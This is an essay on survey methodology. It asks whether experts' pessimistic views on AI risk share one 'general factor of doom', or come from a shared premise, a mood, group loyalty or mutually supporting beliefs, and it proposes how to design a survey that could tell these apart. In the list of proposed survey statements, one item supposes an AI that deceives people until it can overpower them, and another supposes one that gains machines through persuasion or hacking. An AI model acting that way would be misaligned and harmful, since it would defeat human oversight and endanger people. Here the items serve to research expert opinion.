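Someone who gives a gloomy answer to one question about AI risk might give gloomy answers to others for at least four reasons. They may reason from one premise that affects all the answers, respond from an overall mood, adopt the views of a group, or hold beliefs that support one another. Factor analysis could find the same general factor in all four cases. Researchers have begun to distinguish between such explanations in studies of intelligence, but apparently nobody has done so for AI risk.

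### A general factor of doom

Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspected that answers to different questions go together because they reflect a mood. The essay starts with a survey of climate experts about geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Experts who expected severe damage from climate change and had little faith in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering than their optimistic colleagues. Heninger thought they should have been more open to it, since alternatives should look more attractive when the problem is severe and current efforts are failing.

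Heninger guessed that the experts had first decided how doomed the world was and then answered each question to match. To test this, one could ask about things with no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with one degree of warming and how much carbon dioxide the US will emit in 2040. If gloomy answers went together even there, people would probably be answering from a "general factor of doom". Heninger wondered whether the same was true of AI alignment researchers, and listed nine questions:

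1. How soon will someone develop AGI?
2. How fast will takeoff be after that?
3. How fragile are good values, or would a slightly different ethical system be about as good?
4. How difficult is it to teach values to an AI?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, so that it lets people correct it?
6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
7. How likely is human extinction if nobody solves alignment?
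8. How hard is it to design good governance for research that makes AI more capable?
9. How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

Some pairs of answers might correlate for good reasons, but Heninger would be surprised if all nine did, because so many arguments point in different directions. Heninger had a vague impression that many people's answers do correlate, but admitted having no good evidence for it.

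One of the essay's two small pieces of data is Heninger's check of three pairs of questions from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. Each pair matched timelines (how soon human-level AI would arrive) with a tenfold speedup in technological progress, AI vastly smarter than humans within two years, or extinction through loss of control. None of the pairs looked correlated. Heninger couldn't tell whether this meant that the researchers had detailed models of the future or no model at all. Because every pair included timelines, the check can't show whether views on corrigibility and governance are correlated with each other. Noise could also hide a correlation. If half the variance in the answers to each question is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25, which is easy to miss by eye.

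The other piece of evidence was a chart that Rob Bensinger posted on Twitter, warning that it was "wildly out-of-date and chock full of huge outrageous errors." It showed some correlation between answers to two questions about doom, and the answers had two peaks. Taken at face value, it would suggest that most people's P(doom) is close to 0 or 1. Heninger didn't consider it strong evidence, and it looks quite different from the surveys in the previous section, where most answers are low and fewer people give higher ones.

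### What the climate experts said

The climate study only partly supports the mood explanation. It covered 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg recalls that she and her co-author Sonja Zitzelsberger had also expected pessimists to be more open to geoengineering, but the data surprised them. They then looked at the damage each expert expected in their home country rather than worldwide, and found that those who feared heavy damage at home were more open to geoengineering, as they had expected.

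A single mood could hardly produce both results. If three answers depend on a single factor, their correlations are λ₁λ₂, λ₁λ₃ and λ₂λ₃, and the product of these, λ₁²λ₂²λ₃², can't be negative. But opposition to geoengineering rose with expected damage worldwide and fell with expected damage at home. If people who expect more damage worldwide also tend to expect more at home, as seems likely, the product of the three correlations is negative. This assumes that the published results reflect plain correlations. A mood might still be part of the explanation, alongside something like self-interest.

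Pessimists may also have reasons to oppose geoengineering. A commenter called Ape in the coat suggested that people who think climate efforts are insufficient usually have a preferred policy and see geoengineering as competing with it. Another, Lao Mein, pointed out that opposing a remedy is different from thinking it won't work. A later survey of delegates to climate negotiations, reported in *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification* (Cherry and colleagues, 2024), makes both points more plausible. Among delegates who opposed using reflective particles in a climate emergency, 81 percent thought it too risky and 68 percent thought it would crowd out emissions cuts. Someone who already has little hope for emissions cuts could reasonably worry about anything that might weaken them further.

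Some experts do respond to bad news as Heninger thought they should. New Scientist surveyed 120 contributors to the UN's climate reports, according to the Centre for Climate Repair's *IPCC opinions on solar geoengineering*. SRM360 reports that one in three had become more supportive of research into reflecting sunlight because of poor progress on emissions.

### Beliefs that ought to correlate

Kokotajlo replied to Heninger on LessWrong that timelines, takeoff speed and P(doom) should be heavily correlated, and that he was surprised the correlations weren't stronger. The world has less time to prepare if AGI comes soon, and people have less time to react and correct mistakes if takeoff is fast. Both make disaster more likely, so a careful person's answers should go together even if mood doesn't affect them.

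Richard Korzekwa drew the most useful distinction in the discussion. Many gloomy people, he wrote, hold something like the view that current research will fall into AGI by default and with little warning. That premise makes people gloomy about timelines, takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment, the consequences of failing at the first attempt, and coordination. But he couldn't see why it should lead to four other beliefs that often accompany it:

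- Warning shots, meaning smaller disasters that reveal the danger, won't improve anyone's behavior at all.
- Somebody will pour resources into building AGI even if others try seriously to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which does only particular tasks, has no strategic importance.
- Computing power will almost certainly keep getting cheaper at about the usual rate.

Korzekwa thought a broader premise, that AIs, institutions and civilizations are all hard to align, could partly explain these correlations. Kokotajlo agreed that the four should correlate only mildly with timelines and takeoff, and proposed measuring the actual correlations. Any correlation beyond the mild one expected would indicate how much people rely on a general factor of doom.

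The commenter leogao defended correlated answers more broadly, arguing that several of Heninger's questions are different ways of asking about the same underlying model, and that many combinations of answers make no sense. In a footnote, Heninger had suggested testing this by choosing a gloomy or hopeful answer to each of the nine questions at random, then trying to write a plausible future that fits. If most of the 512 combinations yield plausible stories, strong correlations are hard to justify by logic alone.

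leogao's own answers were mixed. They were gloomy on six questions, but leogao thought it fairly easy to teach an AI values and to design good governance, and expected simple failures to come first. None of these brought much comfort. Teaching values had little to do with how leogao expected things to go wrong, good governance would be hard to enforce, and the early failures wouldn't change enough minds.

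### Do short timelines go with fast takeoff?

It is hard to say which beliefs ought to correlate. For example, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On this view, AI that falls short of AGI is already very useful, so it speeds up research and brings AGI closer. Slow takeoff would then go with short timelines, and Heninger described Christiano as thinking that short timelines and *fast* takeoff are anti-correlated.

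Kokotajlo accepted this mechanism but thought another outweighed it. In his view, the harder AGI is to build, the later it will arrive and the more gradual progress toward it will be. He recalled Christiano saying that if AGI came by 2030, takeoff would probably be extremely fast.

Both mechanisms can operate at once. Suppose that across many researchers, the believed difficulty of AGI has a correlation of 0.75 with the length of their timelines and 0.80 with the length of the takeoff they expect, and that these two lengths have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. A partial correlation shows what remains between two answers, x and y, among people with the same answer to a third, z:

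partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

The partial correlation here is (0.50 − 0.60) / √(0.4375 × 0.36), or about −0.25. People with shorter timelines tend to expect a faster takeoff overall, but among people who agree on how hard AGI is, those with shorter timelines tend to expect a slower one.

In a transcribed discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's statement that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact at a later date. It comes sooner only relative to when superintelligence arrives.

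Other arguments also support Christiano's side. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case OpenAI's leaders have made. According to the post, a few fairly cautious companies can coordinate more easily now than many could later. Waiting could also build up a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers might suddenly apply to AI.

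Kokotajlo himself has become less certain. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model he helped build, early automation of coding tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because the modelers assumed that related abilities improve together. But he wrote that he was "not sure that's correct", since a late AGI would arrive in a world with vast computing power. If experts can't agree on the direction of this correlation, finding one in a survey doesn't prove that the respondents' thinking is muddled.

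### Four causes, one factor

A shared premise and a mood both fit the one-factor model easily. F is how strongly someone believes the premise, or how gloomy they are. Group loyalty also fits. If there are two groups, each with its own position on every question, F takes just two values, as with the strict camps discussed earlier.

Loyalty can connect beliefs that have little to do with each other. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) gives the example that political conservatism goes with skepticism of modern art, and notes that social ties reward people for having similar attitudes. In the simulations in *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026), people learn from one another and try to keep their own beliefs consistent. These two behaviors are enough for a group to develop shared preferences about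 things initially unrelated to it.

The fourth explanation needs no common cause at all. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, apply it to mental abilities and call it mutualism. Vocabulary helps a child to reason, for example, and reasoning helps the child to learn words. Even if the limits on a child's abilities are unrelated at the start, the abilities end up correlated. Once growth stops, their model gives

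xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is the level of one ability, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much it gains from each other ability, xⱼ.

For opinions, K can stand for how gloomy someone would be about a question considered alone. Suppose there are four beliefs, K varies equally and independently for each, and every belief gains a fifth of the strength of each of the other three. Solving the four equations gives

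xᵢ = 0.83Kᵢ + 0.42(K₁ + K₂ + K₃ + K₄)

The sum in brackets is the same for all four beliefs, so each pair correlates, here at exactly two-thirds. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.82 reproduces these correlations perfectly, and omega hierarchical is 0.89. By the standards set out earlier, this is a good general factor, although it is just the total of four unrelated leanings. Van der Maas and colleagues note that equal mutual support and one factor with equal loadings always imply the same covariances.

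The same paper describes another possibility, the sampling model, in which each mental test draws on many basic processes and any two tests share some of them. Answers about AI could correlate for the same reason, with no single premise behind them all. If each answer depends equally on 10 of 40 independent considerations, chosen at random, two answers will share 2.5 of them on average and correlate at about 0.25.

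*Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes a warning that any table of positive correlations will support a general factor, whether or not one exists. Unequal tetrad products can rule out a single factor as the only source of the correlations, but they can't rule out a general factor alongside narrower ones.

### Linked beliefs and camps

Beliefs that support each other can produce either a spectrum or two camps, depending on how strongly they are linked. *Measuring the influence of beliefs in belief networks* (2021) uses the Ising model, from the physics of magnets, in which each belief is either "yes" or "no" and tends to match the beliefs linked to it. Paying more attention to a subject strengthens the links, much as cooling a magnet makes its atoms line up.

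Suppose people answer yes or no to eight statements about AI risk, and every pair of statements is linked equally strongly. Each matching pair of answers makes a person's full set of answers 1.22 times as likely as a mismatched pair would. The most common result is then four yes answers, given by 15 percent of people, while only 5 percent answer yes to none and 5 percent to all eight. If the links become twice as strong, without anyone joining a group or learning a new fact, the ratio rises to 1.49. Then only 3 percent of people give four yes answers, while 26 percent give none and 26 percent give eight.

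*Opinion polarization in human communities can emerge as a natural consequence* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people try to reduce contradictions among their beliefs. These are simulations, so they show only that camps could form this way. If camps do form this way, a survey of people who think about AI risk every day might find two camps, while a survey of people who rarely think about it might find a spectrum.

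### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts something different once one goes beyond a single table of correlations.

| Cause | Questions with no logical link | People who agree on the premise | One belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | No correlation | No correlation remains | Others follow only if it is the premise |
| Mood | Correlation | Correlation remains | Others stay put unless the mood changes |
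| Group loyalty | Correlation if the group has a line on both | Correlation remains | Others stay put unless loyalty changes |
| Mutual support | Little correlation, unless other beliefs connect them | Correlation remains between linked beliefs | Linked beliefs follow |

Korzekwa's four beliefs are good candidates for the first test. Michael and colleagues already found a link among language researchers between concern about AGI and concern about large models' carbon footprint. A shared premise explains this link poorly because neither worry implies the other, and so does group loyalty, since the two worries supposedly belong to opposite camps. General wariness of AI explains it better, but so would a habit of agreeing with statements that express concern. Heninger's proposal to check whether people who are gloomy about AI are also gloomy about other fields would help distinguish these two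 explanations, especially if half the statements were hopeful.

Holding a premise fixed requires measuring it well. Suppose a premise fully explains why two answers go together, and each answer has a correlation of 0.7 with it. The two answers then have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. If the survey's question about the premise has a correlation of only 0.8 with what people believe about it, holding responses to that question fixed still leaves a correlation of 0.26 between the two answers. A researcher could easily mistake this remaining correlation for the effect of a mood.

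Researchers who map belief networks often hold all the other answers fixed when they link two beliefs, but this doesn't show whether the beliefs support each other or share a cause. *SimPol* (2026), which covers 23 European countries, compares networks of plain correlations with networks that link two beliefs only if they stay associated after controlling for all the rest. These partial correlations are calculated from the same table as the plain ones. In the example with four beliefs, every partial correlation is 0.29 whether the beliefs support each other or have a single common cause. A network diagram drawn from one survey is therefore no better evidence that beliefs support each other than a factor is that a mood causes them.

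Experiments are more informative because they can show what causes what. One could give people evidence about a single question, such as the future price of computing power, and see which other answers change. *Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic* describes this kind of study, which targeted attitudes with more or fewer connections to others. The evidence has to change the target belief first, which is difficult with AI risk. Neither Field's reading passages nor the long debate between skeptics and concerned experts changed minds much. The effect on other beliefs would also be smaller than the effect on the target. In the four-belief example, pushing one belief moves each of the others a third as far, so detecting these indirect effects takes about nine times as many people as detecting the direct one.

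Following the same people over time is a good substitute. Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and better reasoners made greater gains in vocabulary. Mutualism, unlike the rival theories, predicted this pattern. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. Their simulations also showed that if a rival theory had been true, data like theirs would almost certainly have favored it. A similar study of opinions on AI would test whether, among equally gloomy colleagues, those who expect a faster takeoff go on to lose more of their faith in governance.

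## What survey would settle the matter?

The survey would need several hundred people from clearly defined groups to respond to about 35 statements. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which results would count as evidence of camps, and survey the same people again later, because views on AI change quickly. Nobody seems to have done all of this for AI risk, but two studies of other professions each did part of it.

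### Economists on eighty statements

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, tested whether leading economists split into schools, such as a conservative one around Chicago and a liberal one around Harvard and MIT. They used a panel that the University of Chicago's business school had recruited in equal numbers from seven top departments. Over about a year, 41 economists voted on 80 policy statements. Only 6 percent of the votes directly opposed the majority view.

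Several clustering methods found no division into two or a few camps of roughly equal size, only three or four people who differed from everyone else and from one another. Clustering usually finds groups too readily, so this result is fairly good evidence that no such camps existed. Gordon and Dahl also compared all 820 pairs of economists. Two people from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, were no more likely to agree than any other pair.

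Their most direct test used only statements they expected to divide economists over free markets or inequality. They labeled one answer to each statement the Chicago answer and counted how often each economist gave it. The counts varied no more than chance would predict (p = 0.70). Either two camps or a smooth spectrum from left to right would have made them vary more, so this test found no sign of either.

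A survey on AI could copy the long list of statements, on which the economists cast about 69 votes each. In the earlier example of two camps, members sided with their own camp 79 percent of the time. Over 69 statements, one camp would average 54 worried answers and the other 15, with almost nobody between 25 and 44. Even a panel of 41 people would be enough to reveal that gap, but not to reveal a small camp, since a camp with 5 percent of the profession would have about two members on the panel.

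The economists' unity is a poor guide to what a survey on AI would find. They were much less likely to be uncertain, or to reject the majority view, when a question had a large academic literature. Gordon and Dahl suggest that prior beliefs matter more when evidence is thin, and no one has yet been able to observe a superintelligence.

### Philosophers on thirty questions

For *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments to take a survey, and 931 did. Its thirty questions included "God: theism or atheism?" Bourget and Chalmers scored each answer from −2 to 2 and looked for the main directions in which the answers varied.

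Parallel analysis suggested seven components, which together explained 43 percent of the variance, with the largest explaining only 8 percent. The largest combined belief in God with the views that the mind is not purely physical and that free will exists but is incompatible with determinism. Five versions of factor analysis gave essentially the same first five factors, but the last two depended on the method.

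These figures don't rule out a general factor among philosophers, because Bourget and Chalmers used a rotation that keeps the components uncorrelated and spreads the variance among them, which would hide one. Researchers surveying views on AI should let the factors correlate and choose their method in advance. An earlier web page about the same philosophers, also called *Factor Analysis*, used Kaiser's rule instead of parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, and anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the data can use it to choose the number of factors.

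The philosophers could also reject the choice they were offered. On whether knowledge comes mainly from experience or from reason, 11 percent held an intermediate view, 6 percent accepted both answers and 4 percent rejected both. Specialists rejected such choices more often than other philosophers. However, people with an intermediate view were given the same score, zero, as people who were undecided or didn't know the subject. This matters little when studying correlations, but we have to separate these groups to find out whether the middle is empty. A survey on AI therefore needs a "don't know" option as well as a midpoint.

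Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to guess how their colleagues had answered. The 216 who guessed were off by about 15 percentage points on average. Most proposed divisions of opinion on AI risk rest on similar guesses, so the survey should also ask respondents to predict how each group will answer. If they predict two camps but the answers form a spectrum, the idea of two camps is a stereotype.

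### Whom to ask

The researchers should draw up separate lists of AI safety researchers, other AI researchers and policy specialists before inviting anyone. Each list needs a rule that an outsider could apply, such as having published at certain conferences or worked on a company's safety team. People who already follow the debate about camps shouldn't be able to volunteer.

The survey should report results for each group separately. Among philosophers who took a side on God, 87 percent of those who didn't specialize in religion were atheists, compared with 21 percent of those who did. A sample with equal numbers of specialists and nonspecialists would seem to contain two camps, although the gap might exist mostly because believers are more likely to study religion. Similarly, people who fear AI are probably more likely to go into AI safety. If scores have two peaks in the pooled sample but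 one peak within each group, the divide is between professions.

The pooled results also need weights. If a third of the respondents come from each list but safety researchers make up only 2 percent of the population, an unweighted chart would greatly exaggerate their peak. Murphy and colleagues weight their panel of AI experts to match the lists they recruited from, and report that this didn't change their main conclusions.

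A statement can also mean different things to different groups. "Alignment is hard" might make a safety researcher think of an AI's goals and a policy specialist think of what companies want. To check for this, the researchers can estimate the loadings separately in each group. They should also compare people from different groups who have the same overall score. If they answer one statement very differently, that statement is probably measuring something else as well, and the researchers should check whether their conclusion still holds when they leave it out.

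### What to ask

Each of Aaronson's eight contrasts should become two statements that people rate separately, for example:

| Subject | From the Orthodox column | From the Reform column |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | Engineers at a few AI companies will largely determine whether humanity survives. | War or climate change could threaten civilization as much as AI does. |
| Outreach | Most people will never understand the dangers of AI well enough to judge them. | Campaigners should try to win broad public support for their AI policies. |
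| Main threat | An AI could deceive people until it is able to overpower them. | People could use AI to cause a global catastrophe before any AI acts on its own. |
| Existing systems | The dangers of today's AI are trivial beside those of future AI. | Experiments on today's AI are among the best ways to test safety ideas. |
| Takeoff | AI could go from harmless to unstoppable in less than a year. | People will see an AI disaster coming for decades and fail to prevent it. |
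| Pivotal act | Preventing catastrophe may take one drastic step that stops all dangerous AI projects. | A drastic attempt to stop all dangerous AI projects could itself cause a catastrophe. |
| Science | Academic publishing is too slow for AI safety research. | AI safety researchers need the support of mainstream scientists. |
| Intelligence | A superintelligent AI could get the machines it needs by persuasion or hacking. | An AI would need willing human allies to take over. |

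Daniel Kokotajlo, who answered Aaronson for the Orthodox side, seems to accept both statements about outreach, pivotal acts and science. He wrote that most people don't understand how vaccines work either, but support them because they trust the experts. In the original format he would have had to choose a column. Separate statements also let the survey test whether the two halves of each contrast are opposites, because if they are, people who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other.

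Nearly all sixteen statements express some kind of worry, so people who tend to agree with any statement would appear to be generally worried about AI. The final list should therefore reverse four statements from each column. One reversed statement could be "Experiments on today's AI reveal little about which safety ideas will work."

The next survey should ask Heninger's nine questions, which run from AGI timelines to the enforcement of governance. He wanted a survey of safety researchers with more than two questions about doom. He said the nine might fall into two sets, "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", with correlations within each set but not between them. That would mean there are two dimensions and no general factor of doom.

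The survey should ask for numbers as well as ratings on timelines and takeoff speed, because only numbers can show whether takeoff estimates cluster around months and decades. It should also ask what people expect to happen if progress is fast, separately from whether they expect fast progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would come.

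Five more statements could cover present harms and the power of AI companies, so that the analysis can detect a worldview built on those concerns, if there is one. The last five should be statements that almost everybody accepts, such as "Criminals will use AI to do serious harm," or that almost nobody accepts, such as "AI will almost certainly kill everyone by 2100."

These lopsided statements help distinguish between people near the same end of the scale. In the earlier example where eight similar questions created false peaks, someone one standard deviation more worried than average would say yes to each question 98 percent of the time, and someone two standard deviations more worried would nearly always say yes, so both would usually score eight. If the survey added an equally good statement that only 9 percent of people accept, the first person would accept it 16 percent of the time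 and the second 84 percent.

### How many people to ask

A real survey needs more than the 40 to 45 respondents given earlier, because within each profession it has to estimate the size of the camps, how much their members vary, and how well each statement measures worry.

Small camps increase the required sample size the most. In Lubke and Neale's simulations, the usual way of comparing models was fairly reliable once each camp had 75 members. If only 10 percent of a profession belonged to a worried camp, a survey would need about 750 respondents to include 75 of that camp's members.

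No formula covers every case, but researchers can find the number they need by simulation:

1. Run a pilot survey with about 100 people to get realistic averages and correlations.
2. Build imaginary populations in pairs, one with camps and one with a spectrum, that have the same averages and correlations. Some pairs should have small camps, and some should have camps whose members vary a lot.
3. Draw 1,000 samples of 100 people from each population, then 1,000 samples of 200, 400 and so on, and run the entire planned analysis on every sample.
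4. Choose the smallest size at which the analysis gives the right verdict at least 90 percent of the time for every pair that matters.

Some pairs may be impossible to tell apart with any affordable sample, and it is better to learn this before paying for the survey. A sensible first guess at the sample size is 300 people per profession, or 900 in all.

Recruiting 300 safety researchers could be the hardest part. Only about 7 percent of the people on Murphy and colleagues' lists completed a survey. At that rate, 300 responses would take about 4,300 invitations, compared with about 640 at the philosophers' rate of 47 percent. A higher rate would also limit how far the results could be skewed if one side declined more often. To check for this, the survey team could ask people who decline the full survey two or three questions and see whether they are less worried than those who accept.

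### Predicting hidden answers

The rival models have different parts, so the fairest way to compare them is by how well they predict people's answers. The researchers fit every model to the answers of, say, 80 percent of respondents. For each remaining person, they use most of the answers to predict the rest. A model's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the answers people actually chose. Extra flexibility doesn't improve the score if it only lets a model fit noise.

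In the example with eight yes-or-no statements, suppose one answer is hidden. The chance that it is yes depends on how many of the other seven the person agreed with:

| Agreement with the other seven | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 67% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Spectrum | 56% | 67% | 78% | 89% |

If people fall into two camps, five yeses are enough to identify someone's camp, and further yeses add almost no information. If views form a spectrum, each additional yes suggests that the person is more worried.

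If the spectrum is real, the spectrum model gives the hidden answer only about 2 percent more probability, on average, than the two-camp model does. With one hidden answer per person, the survey would need about 330 people for this advantage to reach twice its standard error. Hiding several of each person's answers, one at a time, would give more information from the same number of people.

### What to decide in advance

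Before anyone sees the answers, the researchers should publish the direction in which they will score each statement, the models they will compare and the order of the analysis. A reasonable order would be:

1. Check whether the statements work the same way in each profession.
2. Count the factors by parallel analysis, using correlations that allow for lopsided answers, and measure the strength of any general factor.
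3. Fit the models to the individual answers. They should include strict camps, a spectrum, several factors, and camps that also vary by degree. One version of the last should let the camps differ only in their average worry, since the usual comparison easily misses such camps.
4. Compare how well the models predict hidden answers.
5. Run the dip test on the scores for each factor, and use the comparison curve as a check.
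6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 within each profession.

The following table gives the results that would favor each view:

| Verdict | Factors | Scores | Best at predicting hidden answers | Best description of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | A good general factor | Two peaks | Two strict camps | The name of a camp |
| One spectrum | A good general factor | No significant dip | One factor | One number |
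| Camps that also vary by degree | A general factor, perhaps with narrower ones | Two peaks, with a wide spread around each | Two camps with a spectrum inside each | A camp and a number |
| Several dimensions | Two or more, with a weak general factor or none | No significant dip on any factor | Several factors | Several numbers |
| No structure | None beyond what chance would produce | No more spread than chance would produce | The same probabilities for everyone | Their answer to each statement |

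A verdict should require every result in the row, and the best model should predict better than the next best by at least two standard errors. Otherwise the result is undecided, with one exception. If a model with many small camps predicts no better than a single factor, the verdict should be a spectrum, because the single-factor model is simpler. A significant dip in the scores on one of several factors would mean that views form camps only on that factor's subject, such as takeoff speed.

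### Asking again

One survey can't settle the matter for long. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict AI's progress on software tasks, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. A result of 3.1 hours came out on May 8, before the survey closed. A few months earlier, performance on a hard programming test had exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

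Averages hide much of the movement in opinion. Over nine months, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 on the panel's ten-point scale. But about a quarter of the participants the institute followed moved by more than a full point, 15 percent up and 11 percent down. If those who moved up started above the middle and those who moved down started below it, a spectrum could have begun to split into two camps while the average barely changed. Researchers can see where the people in the middle went only by following the same individuals over time.

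Changes in who answers a survey can look like changes in opinion. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, warn against tracking the average of a panel whose membership changes, and recommend following groups with fixed membership. Suppose safety researchers average 4.5 on a five-point scale of worry and everyone else averages 2.5. If safety researchers grow from 10 to 30 percent of respondents, the overall average rises from 2.7 to 3.1 even though nobody has become more worried.

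The same people should therefore rate the same core statements every six months or so. Comparing them with a fresh sample each time would show whether taking part had changed their views. The statements should name calendar years, because someone who consistently expects AGI in 2037 would disagree in 2026 that it will arrive "within ten years" but agree in 2028.

### Data that already exist

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to this design. It surveys the same people every month, and Murphy and colleagues plan to continue for at least three years and to return to earlier questions. But safety researchers are not one of its four expert groups, and at launch each group had only 57 to 96 participants, too few to look for camps within a profession. Participants mostly forecast measurable events, so their answers can't show whether someone who expects a fast takeoff also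 distrusts public outreach. The cheapest way to start would probably be to add the 35 statements to one of the monthly surveys and recruit safety researchers separately.

Anyone could use AI Impacts' public survey data from 2023 to run a dip test on P(doom) and to check how well a researcher's answers to some questions predict their answers to others. However, different researchers got different questions, most of which asked for dates or probabilities. As Heninger points out about the 2022 edition, the survey covered machine-learning researchers, so its results may be poor evidence about the views of people who work on safety.

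Karger and colleagues collected both forecasts and policy preferences, which is the right combination, but they asked about the economy. Field's nine agreement statements are on the right subject, but nine would be too few even if the individual answers became public. The 2022 survey of language researchers asked each person for far more opinions, but it predates ChatGPT.
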